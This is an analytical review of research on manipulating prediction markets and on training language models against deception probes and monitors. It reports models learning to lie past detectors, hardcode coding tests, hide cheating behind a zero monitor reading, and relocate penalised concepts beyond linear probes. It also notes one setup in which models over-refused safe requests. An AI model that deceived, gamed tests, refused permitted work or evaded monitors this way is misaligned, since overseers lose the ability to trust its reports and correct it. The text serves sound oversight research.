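Early laboratory experiments found that manipulation did little harm to the accuracy of prices. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter had people trade an asset that would pay one of three amounts. They ruled out one wrong amount for half the traders and the other wrong amount for the rest, so the traders together had enough information to work out the true value. In some sessions, they paid certain traders a bonus that rose with the median price. These traders tried to push the price up, but it stayed about as accurate as it was without the bonuses. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, explain that the other traders knew the direction of the bias and could allow for it.

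A 2007 experiment by Oprea and colleagues added observers who watched the market and guessed whether a share would pay 0 or 100. The manipulators earned a bonus for each observer who guessed a target value, which the experimenters chose without regard to the truth. The manipulators tried to move the price, but made neither the price nor the observers' guesses less accurate.

In both experiments, the manipulators also bore their own trading losses, so distorting the price cost them money. Several manipulators shared an aim, and each would have preferred that the others pay for it. A single manipulator who didn't care about losses would be a harder test.

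### Why a manipulator can attract informed traders

Hanson and Oprea argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that manipulation can make prices more accurate. They adapt economist Albert Kyle's standard model, in which some traders know an asset's value and others, called noise traders, buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price at its best estimate of the value. Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who wants the price to be near some target. The market maker adjusts for the target it expects the manipulator to have, so only the unpredictable part of the manipulator's orders moves the price. That part acts as extra noise, which gives informed traders more to gain and encourages more people to become informed.

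Suppose N traders in Kyle's model know an asset's value exactly. Let σᵥ be the standard deviation of the value and σᵤ that of the noise orders. Each informed trader then expects to earn σᵤσᵥ/((N + 1)√N), and the price leaves 1/(N + 1) of the variance in the value unexplained.

Suppose σᵤσᵥ is $10 and learning the value costs $1.90. Before that cost, two informed traders would earn $2.36 each, but three would earn only $1.44 each. So two people pay for the information, and the price leaves a third of the value's variance unexplained. If a manipulator doubles the noise (σᵤ), four informed traders can earn $2.00 each, and the unexplained share falls to a fifth.

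The improvement comes entirely from the two new traders. If nobody could enter, the original two would double their orders and the price would be exactly as accurate as before. If they also couldn't afford larger orders, the unexplained share would rise from a third to two thirds. An internal market with a fixed set of traders and tight budgets is closest to this last case.

### A manipulator with a third of the money

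Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to strongly favor manipulators. Eight traders bought and sold shares that paid 100 if an event called Black occurred and nothing if White occurred. Each trader received a private hint that was right two thirds of the time. Separate forecasters watched the trading and divided a budget between Black and White. They earned more when they put more on the event that occurred.

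The manipulator knew which event would occur and had 1,200 units of cash, a third of the money in the market, while each ordinary trader had 300. The manipulator was paid only for how much the forecasters put on the wrong event, earning $6.25 for a round in which they put half their budget on it and $12.50 if they put all of it there. Deck and colleagues compare this to a terrorist who knows the target of an attack and would accept any trading loss to hide it.

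The researchers ran one session of 20 three-minute rounds for each condition. The table compares average prices and the forecasters' investments with the best estimate possible from all eight hints.

| Session | Forecasters | Correlation of price with best estimate | Correlation of forecasts with best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulator | 10 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| No manipulator, 50% more cash | 10 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
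| Manipulator in 16 of 20 rounds | 30 | 0.02 | −0.37 to 0.08, depending on experience |

The session with extra cash shows that the cash alone did not ruin the prices. Inexperienced forecasters did worst under manipulation and tended to favor the event that did not occur. The manipulators mostly kept prices near 50 instead of always pushing them the wrong way. The average price was about 8 points from 50 in rounds with a manipulator and about 16 points away in the others.

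This is clear evidence that a well-funded manipulator can ruin a price, but it comes from only one group of eight traders per condition. The 20 rounds in a session are not independent, because the same eight people traded in all of them. The researchers also reset everyone's cash at the start of each round, so a trader who profited from a false price couldn't use the winnings to make larger corrections later, and a manipulator who lost money started again with 1,200 units. Replacing the manipulator's losses each round resembles the endless subsidy that no logical inductor can absorb.

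However, letting people keep their money might not have helped. The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of the rounds in which they were active, even though nobody paid them for trading profits, while ordinary traders lost 9% of their cash on average. Knowing the true outcome gave the manipulators an advantage over ordinary traders.

The market's unfilled offers still contained some information that its prices did not. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the offers to buy or sell. In the rounds with a manipulator, the balance of unfilled offers to buy and sell still differed significantly between Black and White, but the average price did not. The five most successful forecasters in that session followed the unfilled offers, while the five least successful followed the price. Deck and colleagues warn that a more sophisticated manipulator might learn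 to distort the offers too.

### Price shifts that lasted for months

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, found that prices recovered slowly from manipulation, although economists have often assumed that other traders quickly undo it. Recovery was much faster in a much smaller 1998 study by Colin Camerer, who placed bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds seems to have disappeared within about 20 minutes.

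Researchers ran an experiment in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet on thousands of questions with a play currency that could be turned into charitable donations. In each market, they randomly chose whether to push the price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5, or leave it alone. The initial 10-point gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. A determined manipulator could probably have done more, since nobody paid the researchers to mislead anyone and they made only one trade in each market they pushed.

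The experiment measured how long the shifts lasted, but not their effect on accuracy. If the original prices were well calibrated, a random shift of 5 points adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected squared error, and the 2.8 points left after 60 days add about 0.0008. But a small error can still change a decision. Suppose an alarming sentence has a price of 0.22 and overseers stop plans at 0.20. A push of 5 points lowers the price to 0.17. At the rate of recovery Rasooly and Rozzi measured, it would be about 0.19 two months later, still below the threshold.

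They explain the slow recovery with a model in which traders dislike risk and have limited money. After someone pushes a price up, the others have to bet against that person to bring it back down, and each will take on only limited risk. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a price pushed from 0.50 to 0.55 recovered only about 40% of the way. When traders instead adopted the market price as their own belief, they treated the push as new information, and the price didn't recover at all.

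The differences between markets fit this explanation. On questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, prices recovered 47% of the shift within a week, compared with 23% on other questions. Markets with more traders than the median recovered 33%, and those with fewer recovered 17%. Neither difference was quite statistically significant, but the difference between markets with and without much recent trading was.

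Play money doesn't seem to explain the slow recovery. In a follow-up with 110 markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi shifted prices by 4 points, and the prices again recovered only partly within about a week. The main experiment's results apply best to thinly traded questions, because it left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move by 5 points, and the average market had 27 traders. A question about whether one particular plan disables its monitors might well be thinly traded.

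### Prices and average beliefs

Even without a manipulator, a price can differ from the traders' average belief. Charles Manski proved this in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006), using a model in which traders have equal amounts of money, want only to maximise their expected profit, and are each too small to move the price. Every trader then bets all their money on the event if their belief is above the price, or against it if their belief is below.

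Suppose the price is 0.20. A dollar buys five shares that pay if the event happens, or 1.25 shares that pay if it doesn't. The numbers of shares on the two sides have to match, so a fifth of the money must be on the event. We can therefore infer from the price only that 20% of traders have a belief above 0.20. The average belief of all traders could be anywhere between 0.04 and 0.36. In general, if the price is p, the average could be anywhere between p² and 2p − p².

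For example, two traders with a belief of 0.95 and eight with a belief of 0.15 produce a price of 0.20, although their average belief is 0.31. Two traders at 0.25 and eight at 0.01 produce the same price with an average belief of about 0.06. The price also depends on how traders size their bets. If each trader maximised the expected logarithm of its wealth, which leads to smaller bets, the price would equal the average belief weighted by wealth. The second group's price would then be about 0.06 instead of 0.20.

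Budgets affect the price too. If developers halved the money of the two traders in Manski's model who believe the probability is 0.25, the price would fall from 0.20 to 0.11, although nobody's belief had changed. A developer who sets the budgets in an internal market therefore partly sets its prices.

A logical inductor's accuracy comes from traders that profit by being right, and some of them have no belief about the sentence being priced. Overseers should therefore read the price as the market's forecast, not as a summary of what its traders believe.

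### Learning programs that under-react to information

The traders in an internal market would be programs, and some kinds of program learn to distort prices without anyone rewarding them for it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated markets based on Kyle's model, usually with two informed traders. Both traders used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation. In every round, both programs were given the exact value an asset would have at the end of the round, and each decided how much to buy or sell. They couldn't communicate and had no information about the other traders.

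Two informed traders earn more if both limit their trading. Suppose an asset is usually worth 1, both traders know it will be worth 2 this round, and the price moves in proportion to the orders. If each trader maximises its own profit given the other's order, their trades move the price to 1.67. If they acted as a cartel, each would trade three quarters as much, the price would reach only 1.50, and each would earn 12.5% more. But either trader could earn even more in that round by trading more while the other did not, which normally makes such a cartel difficult to sustain.

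The programs learned to hold back anyway. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 independent simulations in each experiment and counted a simulation as finished only when neither program's strategy had changed for a million rounds. This took from about 20 million to 50 billion rounds, depending on the experiment. Across a wide range of settings, the programs earned higher profits than competing traders would have. Prices became less informative as these extra profits grew.

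In markets with little noise, the programs learned to punish each other through the price. Each program could see the previous round's price and value. Both traded cautiously after a round in which the price had reacted moderately to the value, and aggressively after one in which it had reacted strongly. Their profits fell when both traded aggressively, so a program that traded aggressively while the other was cautious would gain for one round and then lose profit.

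Dou and colleagues explain how programs with no understanding of each other develop this pattern. Early in training, both programs try actions at random, and aggressive trading is very profitable, but it becomes less so once both do it. Through occasional random experiments, they then find that cautious trading earns more after a moderate price reaction. As both adopt it, moderate reactions become more common, which reinforces the pattern. The pattern also requires many investors who bet against price movements regardless of the news. Otherwise, the informed traders must trade so cautiously to protect their information that the price shows too little about who traded more aggressively than the others.

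When noise is high, or there are few such investors, the programs trade cautiously because of a mistake in learning. Suppose aggressive trading earns 11 on average and cautious trading earns 10. A run of bad luck lowers the program's estimate for aggressive trading to 9. The program then switches to cautious trading and rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. If a run of good luck raises the estimate to 13, the program keeps trading aggressively and later results bring the estimate back to 11, so only the pessimistic errors last. Noise affects large orders most, so the programs tend to abandon aggressive trading too early. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and they call the punishment mechanism collusion through "artificial intelligence".

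Reducing noise weakens the learning mistake but makes it easier for the programs to detect and punish aggressive trading. Adding informed traders helps against both problems.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was none. They define collusion by behaviour and profits, not intent. The dispute matters little to anyone who relies on the price, because under-reaction makes the price less informative whether or not it counts as collusion.

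A true logical inductor has some protection against under-reaction as long as sentences keep settling, because some of its traders trade more aggressively and profit when prices move too little. A practical internal market might instead have a few large traders trained by reinforcement learning, which would make it much more like the simulations. Suppose evidence justified raising an alarming sentence's price from 0.10 to 0.40. With the same proportions as in the example above, two competing traders would raise it to 0.30, and a cartel would raise it only to 0.25.

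### What carries over to an internal market

In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, the manipulator ruined prices with a third of the money, but the researchers restored its cash every round. The developers' subsidised seller started with far more money than the other traders and still ran out when sentences kept settling. An internal market's resistance to manipulation therefore depends less on the manipulator's starting money than on whether developers keep refilling its account.

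The recovery that Hanson and Oprea describe depends on outsiders who notice a chance to profit and pay to become informed. A logical inductor also gets new traders, but they arrive on a fixed schedule whether or not anyone is manipulating a price. The manipulator's losses enrich traders that already have the right information but don't bring in more of them. Developers could imitate outside entry by training new traders on any topic where the existing ones make unusually large profits. They would have to do this for alarming sentences too, even though the new traders might raise prices the developers wanted to lower.

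Programs that copy the price are a risk in an internal market, as they are in markets of people. A logical inductor's traders can base their orders on any past price, so some will treat a distorted price as new information. They lose money when the sentences settle against them, but until then they can prolong the distortion. The result for questions that also appear on Metaculus suggests that access to an independent forecast would help, as long as nobody had penalised that forecast too.

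Unlike people who watch an ordinary exchange, overseers of an internal market could calculate what each trader would buy or sell at prices the market never posted, because each trader's order is a function of the prices. They could also remove a suspected manipulator from the calculation and search for the price that the remaining traders would support. The successful forecasters did a less powerful version of this when they looked at unfilled offers.

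The recalculated price would still reflect the manipulator's earlier effects, because the other traders' money and holdings depend on past trades. It also wouldn't show the kind of under-reaction Dou and colleagues found. If every informed trader has learned to hold back, removing one of them takes away information without making the others trade more aggressively.

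## Experiments that trained language models against internal readouts

Several groups have trained language models against probes, the closest thing to a market price in working AI systems. As a language model reads and writes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. To build a probe for deception, researchers record the activations for a few thousand answers they know to be honest or deceptive, then fit weights w and a constant b that separate the two groups. For a new answer with activations h, the simplest probes compute w·h + b and convert the result into a number between 0 and 1, which people read as the chance that the answer is deceptive.

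Researchers fit a probe after the network has formed its concepts, whereas a market produces its prices as it forms its beliefs. Traders also profit from correcting those prices. If further training changes the network, the probe's weights stay the same, and its readings go uncorrected until somebody fits a new probe.

### Training on a lie detector's labels

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a probe helps decide which answers earn a reward. They built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one example, the model runs an entertainment app whose log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive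 one denies it.

They fitted the probe on 5% of the examples and used simulated labellers for the rest. These labellers preferred lies unless the probe exposed them. An unflagged lie earned 2, a truthful answer 1, and a flagged lie −1. Under the paper's formula, labellers choose an unflagged lie over the truth 73% of the time and a flagged lie 12% of the time. (The paper gives the second figure as 5%, which doesn't follow from these rewards.)

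Under these rewards, a model that lies without regard to the probe gets an average reward of 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, where t is the fraction of lies the probe catches. This exceeds the reward of 1 for honesty only if the probe catches fewer than a third of lies. So if a model lies most of the time even though the probe catches more than half of ordinary lies, the model must have learned during training to tell lies that the probe misses.

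Whether this happened depended on the training method. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict the labellers' choices. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns only from the fixed pairs of answers. The table gives results for three of the trained models on the same 100 questions.

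| Method | Lies the probe catches | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, the share of deceptive answers jumped to over 85% once the probe caught fewer than about three quarters of lies. Under DPO it rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic probes. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to GRPO giving the model direct feedback on which of its own answers got past the probe, while DPO gives it only one pair of answers per question.

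GRPO also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. This penalty, called KL regularisation, has a weight β. In theory, the best policy under it multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A lie that the probe would miss gets a reward 1 higher than a truthful answer, so training multiplies its odds relative to the truth by exp(1/β). If the reference model gives 10,000 truthful answers for every such lie, a β of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 148, and these lies make up 1.5% of answers. A β of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and they make up 69%.

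The experiment showed a similar dependence. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the share of deceptive answers fell towards zero as β rose. With a probe that caught about 90%, β mattered much less, apparently because the reward model never learned from the few lies that escaped detection.

Cundy and Gleave measured evasion by running the trained model's answers through the original model and applying the probe there, so the evasion they measured came from changes in the answers, not from changes inside the trained model. Many of the undetected lies scored below the probe's threshold but still well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms. Informed buyers who stopped at a price of 0.19 left similar evidence just below the overseers' threshold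 of 0.20.

These results come from one dataset and from Llama models with at most 8 billion parameters, which Meta had already trained to be honest. Deception showed no clear trend with model size. Cundy and Gleave expect probes to be more accurate on larger models, but they also expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn what a probe misses. They recommend using a probe that detects more than 90% of lies and a second monitor that is not used in training.

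### Cheating on coding tests

The experiment is somewhat artificial because the simulated labellers rewarded undetected lies directly. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a coding task in which the model cheats without being asked to. It has to write a program that passes some tests, and it can either solve the problem or hardcode the tests by writing a program that just returns the expected answers.

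Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on this task with a penalty from a deception probe and sorted the outcomes. The model may stay honest. It may write deceptive text that the probe flags, which the penalty discourages. It may write deceptive text while its activations change so that the probe no longer responds, which they call obfuscated activations. Or it may write a kind of deceptive text that the probe doesn't flag, which they call an obfuscated policy.

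The researchers found that obfuscated activations came from drift in the model's internal representations, which training on the task caused with or without a penalty. The penalty itself encouraged only obfuscated policies, and they show theoretically that policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, should behave this way.

The reason is visible in the derivative of the average score. Suppose the model writes answer y with probability π(y) and the probe gives it the score s(y). The average score is Σ π(y)s(y), and a small step of training changes it by

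Σ s(y) dπ(y) + Σ π(y) ds(y).

The first sum covers changes in which answers the model writes, and the second covers changes in how the probe scores a given answer. For example, suppose 60% of answers are honest and score 0.1, while 40% are cheats and score 0.9. The average score is 0.42. It falls to 0.1 if the model stops cheating, or if the model cheats just as often but its cheats now score 0.1. Policy gradient methods treat the score as a fixed number, so the penalty acts only through the first sum. The model can still shift toward cheating answers that score low from the start.

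Training produced honest models when the penalty and the KL regularisation were both strong enough. One version of the abstract reads that such settings "can yield honest policies", while the ICML version uses the stronger word "reliably". Zhou and Tao (2026) reused the coding task in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* and write that the outcome depends jointly on detector strength, regularisation and optimisation pressure. They note that cheating and evading the probe were both common at a β of 0.0001.

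### What becomes of a penalised concept

If drift alone can ruin a probe, overseers need to know how much more damage a penalty adds. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), by Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, provides the most detailed measurements. It compares penalties that act through both sums above with penalties that act only through the first.

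In one experiment, a model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and the instructions told it not to open a file that contained the target. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file, and the share of puzzles it solved honestly rose to 96–98%. A penalty based on a random direction in the activations had no such effect. Models trained with the probe penalty also opened a forbidden solution file in at most 0.4% of chess puzzles, a task they had never trained on, compared with 99% after ordinary training.

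Honest work was unusually attractive in this experiment because it could earn the full reward. The prompt gave a range that contained the target, and the target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model that noticed this didn't need to cheat. In tasks where honest work earns less than cheating, the same penalty would have to outweigh the reward lost by not cheating.

Fel and colleagues then checked whether the probe they had fitted before training still worked. In the table, the puzzle rows show balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on forbidden actions and its accuracy on permitted ones. The other rows show AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random example of the bad behaviour above a random example without it. On both measures, random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

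| Experiment | How the penalty acted | Original probe before | Original probe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle | Through the activations as well | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Number puzzle | Through the reward only | 0.98 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Harmful answers | Through the activations as well | 0.87 | 0.58 to 0.64 |
| Harmful answers | Through the reward only | 0.87 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Harmful answers | No penalty on harm | 0.87 | 0.87 |

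Drift without a penalty therefore did no measurable damage in the runs on harmful answers, which lasted 50 updates. The coding task in *The Obfuscation Atlas* evidently changed its models more. How far a probe decays without a penalty seems to depend on what else the training changes, so researchers need a comparison run without the penalty before they blame it for a failed probe.

The runs on harmful answers re-examined a more optimistic result from Libon and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, found that a fixed probe is easy to exploit when used as a training target, but that training against continually updated probes substantially reduced harmful answers. The concepts also stayed linearly encoded, meaning that they could still be read from a weighted sum of activations. Libon and colleagues concluded that developers can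 use their method without losing oversight.

Fel and colleagues agree that a new linear probe can still find harmfulness after such training, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. But the original probe failed even when the researchers trained against a probe that they kept updating. After 400 updates of one model, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not. The two papers differ mainly on what counts as keeping oversight, since a new probe helps only people who know that the old one has failed.

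Using a score only as a reward had its own drawbacks. The best version took its score from a frozen copy of the original model and cut a standard measure of harmfulness from about 0.70 to 0.01, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for Libon and colleagues' method. But the resulting models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10% for the other method. With longer training, their answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless. The researchers ran each of these settings only once.

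### Moved, erased or scrambled

A probe can stop working because the information is gone from the model or because it has moved elsewhere in the model, and overseers need to know which. Fel and colleagues separated these possibilities using photographs of birds. In the training set, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so a model could classify the birds perfectly from the background alone. The researchers penalised the model according to how much its answer depended on its own representation of the background. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 52% to between 93% and 98%.

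When the penalty applied to a fixed direction in the activations, the network learned to store the image's background along a different direction. The original probe could no longer detect it, but a new linear probe could. Under some versions of the penalty, images with land and water backgrounds produced the same activations in the probed layer, so neither the original probe nor a new, more flexible one could distinguish them.

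A third result came from methods that erase a concept by equalising its averages. After one such method was applied, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still detected the background with an AUROC above 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later.

A network can store a concept in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Suppose x is +1 for water images and −1 for land images, and c is another feature that is equally often +1 and −1 in each group. If the network stores c and the product xc, both average 0 over water images and over land images, so no weighted sum of them can separate water from land. A later layer can still recover x by multiplying xc by c, because c² = 1.

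Fel and colleagues also derived how fast a concept moves to a new encoding in a two-layer linear network. If researchers remove the direction that carries an unwanted feature and then continue training, the feature's new encoding initially grows at a rate of about ‖Pw‖β. Here β is the feature's weight in the best linear prediction of the answer (not the KL weight from earlier), and ‖Pw‖ is the size of the output weights that remain after the removal. The formula has no term for concealment. The feature returns because it still helps with the task, and the more it helps, the faster it returns.

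Repeating the removal doesn't necessarily solve this. In a small simulated network, when the researchers removed the feature's current direction every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between removals. When they removed it every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the feature's variation, but a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The network's accuracy stayed at 0.80, although no network could have exceeded 0.65 without the feature. This is one run of a toy model, but it shows that frequently correcting a linear readout can lead a network to encode information in a form the readout can't detect.

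These experiments support a sequence of checks. If the original probe stops detecting the concept, overseers can fit a new linear probe at the same layer, then a nonlinear one, then probes at other layers, and finally have a separate model judge the output. Each check requires fewer assumptions than the one before about how the network stores the concept. Judging the output, however, doesn't show whether the network represents the concept at all.

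### When a reading of zero means nothing

Zhou and Tao tested whether a low reading can be trusted. If it can't, all of these checks matter more. They trained models on the coding task while penalising a measure of how early the model commits to its answer. They cut off the model's written reasoning partway through, had it answer immediately, and counted how often that answer matched its eventual one. Early commitment can be a sign of cheating in this task because a hardcoded answer is available from the start. Before training, the measure distinguished cheating from other answers with an AUROC of about 0.75.

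They trained six models this way, three with several cut-off points and three with one, varying only the random seed within each group. All six had a final median score of exactly zero, but three cheated in 9% to 16% of answers and the other three in 88% to 94%, compared with 98% for a model trained without a monitor. Learning that the median was zero would therefore not change an overseer's odds on whether a model had a low or high cheating rate.

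Averages didn't help distinguish the models either. Among the models with one cut-off point, the heavy cheater averaged 0.02, while the two that cheated less averaged 0.13 and 0.15. The heavy cheaters came to commit later in their reasoning but kept cheating. Two of them still hardcoded the tests, while most of the third's cheats were of another kind that Zhou and Tao didn't identify. A set of tests the models had never seen did distinguish them. In the better models, 70% to 79% of the programs that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones, compared with at most 3.4% in the worse models.

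This result follows partly from the form of the penalty, which applied only when an answer committed earlier than the average of its group. Training therefore always pushed towards later commitment, and a zero was easy to reach. Three runs per method are also too few to show how often each outcome occurs, but they do show that the same reading is compatible with both.

Zhou and Tao trained three more models against a probe, and all three cheated in at least 95% of answers. This was not a fair test of probes, because the researchers had checked the probe at the end of the model's code but, during training, read it after an extra question and answer about truthfulness. In that position its score was about 0.000000001 from the first recorded step, so the models trained almost as if they had no monitor. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*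 (2026) reports a related weakness. Probes that averaged over an answer, or read only its last token, were highly sensitive to the answer's length and became easy to evade as answers grew longer during training. A probe that learned which parts of the answer to weight was more robust. In both cases the problem was where the researchers read the probe, and they could not have detected it from a low score.

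### Restoring the link between reasoning and action

Training can sometimes restore lost readability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) studied chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which people or other models can check for signs of misbehaviour. They took three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor and trained each to make its reasoning more informative about what it does next.

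Their training reward compares an output's probability after the reasoning that led to it with its average probability after several samples of reasoning for the same prompt. Suppose there are four samples, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83, before an adjustment for the output's length. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be 0, because its own reasoning would be no better than the others for predicting it. The training doesn't use a monitor, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade.

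A model could earn this reward by turning its reasoning into a private code. To discourage that, Anwar and colleagues limit how much the model can change the outputs it produces from a given piece of reasoning. The table shows the effect on a coding model that had learned, through earlier training against a monitor, to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning.

| Model | Answers that cheat | Answers that pass all tests | Cheats the monitor catches | Other answers it flags |
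|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| New training without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| New training with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Multiplying these averages gives a drop in undetected cheats from about 85% of all answers to about 17% with the limit and 5% without it. But the version without the limit raised false alarms on a fifth of other answers and solved fewer than half as many problems.

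Another of the three models had learned from synthetic documents to deny defects in products it was supporting. After training with the limit, it denied them in 24.5% of the relevant cases instead of 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials instead of 39.5%. The third model had learned to keep its reasoning short. It regained 56% of its lost readability on a science benchmark while keeping 80% of the savings in length, but regained only 24% on a mathematics benchmark.

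Behaviour changed along with readability. Most of the coding model's improvement came from writing different reasoning that led to correct programs, rather than from describing the same cheating more openly. That is good for users, but it makes the effect on readability harder to isolate. Anwar and colleagues had also deliberately damaged the reasoning of two of the models, and for the third they recreated another team's damaged model. They haven't tested whether the gains survive further training against a monitor.

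### Predictions for prices, and the limits of the analogy

If developers use the market's price for an alarming sentence only as a reward signal for the component that writes plans, and the penalty's gradient doesn't update the market, the prices should stay roughly as accurate as before on familiar kinds of plan. The plans should then become safer, or shift towards dangers that the market prices too low. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that safer plans are more likely when the market already flags nearly all dangerous plans and training keeps the planner close to a trusted reference. Their catch rates, such as 75% or 90%, depend on their dataset and rewards and shouldn't carry over.

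If the gradient also reaches the market's internals, developers should expect much worse results. The probe's AUROC of 0.30 suggests that heavy training could reverse the ranking, so that dangerous plans have lower prices than safe ones. Lowering every price by the same amount, as in the earlier calculation with a quadratic score, would preserve the order.

When a probe fails, somebody has to notice, collect labelled examples and fit a replacement. A market has the advantage that its traders correct wrong prices whenever sentences settle, because they can profit from doing so. Traders can also be any efficient program, so they may be able to detect patterns that no weighted sum can. But both kinds of repair depend on learning the truth. Fel and colleagues could fit new probes because they had answers that people had already labelled harmful or safe. A market whose alarming sentences never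 settle has no such labels, which is why about $12 was enough to hold a false price forever.

Information about a danger may also persist for different reasons in a network and a market. In a network, a penalised concept reappears because the task still rewards its use. In a market, traders keep using information about a danger because they profit from trading on sentences that nobody has penalised, such as the one about the status signal. Asking the market about a neighbouring sentence is therefore the nearest counterpart to fitting a new probe to a network. If developers delete the informed traders, the acting policy may perform just as well using its own estimates, so its training would not restore the lost information to the market.

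The analogy is weakest on whether the system acts on the number people read. A probe reads the same network that chooses the answer, although that network can represent a concept without using it to choose. A price comes from a separate market, and an acting policy can ignore it. In the puzzle experiment, the score improved behaviour even when a different, frozen model supplied it, because the reward depended on the score. If a penalty changes the market's price but not the policy's reward, the policy has no reason to change its plans.

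Zhou and Tao's result applies most directly to readable credences because it depends on training pressure, not on how the readout works. After developers have penalised high readable credence in "this plan disables its monitors", a safe system and a dangerous one could both show a value near zero. The earlier checks against credences in related sentences would expose only some failures. To tell the two systems apart, overseers would need the equivalent of the hidden tests, which means running some of the plans in a sealed environment and recording what happens to the monitors.

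## Ways to use credences that apply less pressure than a penalty

A penalty on credences acts on a system at every step of training. Developers can apply much less pressure by training their systems without the credences and using them only to choose which finished system to deploy. No system then learns to produce low credences, but the choice still favours systems whose readings are low by mistake. A simple model shows by how much.

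### Choosing among finished systems

The model measures risk in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out the probabilities near 0. Suppose each system's reading is its true risk plus an error, and the two are independent standard normal variables. If developers build 100 systems and pick the one with the lowest reading, that reading will be about 3.5 below the average. Half of that gap comes from error, so the system's true risk is only about 1.8 below the average.

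If a typical system has a 10% risk, the one developers choose has a credence of about 0.3% and a real risk of about 2%. The credence understates the risk roughly sixfold, but the developers have still cut the risk from 10% to 2%. Credences therefore help developers choose a system, as long as nobody treats the chosen system's credence as its real risk.

This changes if some readouts are broken. Suppose 1% of systems have a readout that always gives the lowest possible reading, whatever the true risk. A group of 100 systems then has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of these, and if it does, developers who choose the system with the lowest reading will pick one with a broken readout. If broken readouts are as common in safe systems as in dangerous ones, that system is on average no safer than one chosen at random. All values in the table are averages in log-odds, relative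 to the average system.

| Systems to choose from | Lowest reading if all readouts work | True value if all readouts work | Chance of picking a broken readout if 1% are broken | True value if 1% are broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.2 | −1.1 | 10% | −0.98 |
| 25 | −2.8 | −1.4 | 22% | −1.08 |
| 100 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 63% | −0.65 |
| 1,000 | −4.6 | −2.3 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

With 1% of readouts broken, the benefit of picking the system with the lowest reading peaks at around 25 systems and disappears by 1,000. Developers do better if they choose less greedily. With 100 systems, picking at random from the ten lowest readings instead of always taking the lowest reduces the chance of choosing a system with a broken readout from 63% to 10%, and improves the average true value from −0.65 to about −1.1.

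Selecting one of 100 systems multiplies the chance of any flaw by at most 100, because the chosen system can have a flaw only if at least one candidate has it. If one system in a million has a broken readout, the chance that the chosen system has one is at most 1 in 10,000. A penalty has no such limit, because training can create a flaw that no system had at the start.

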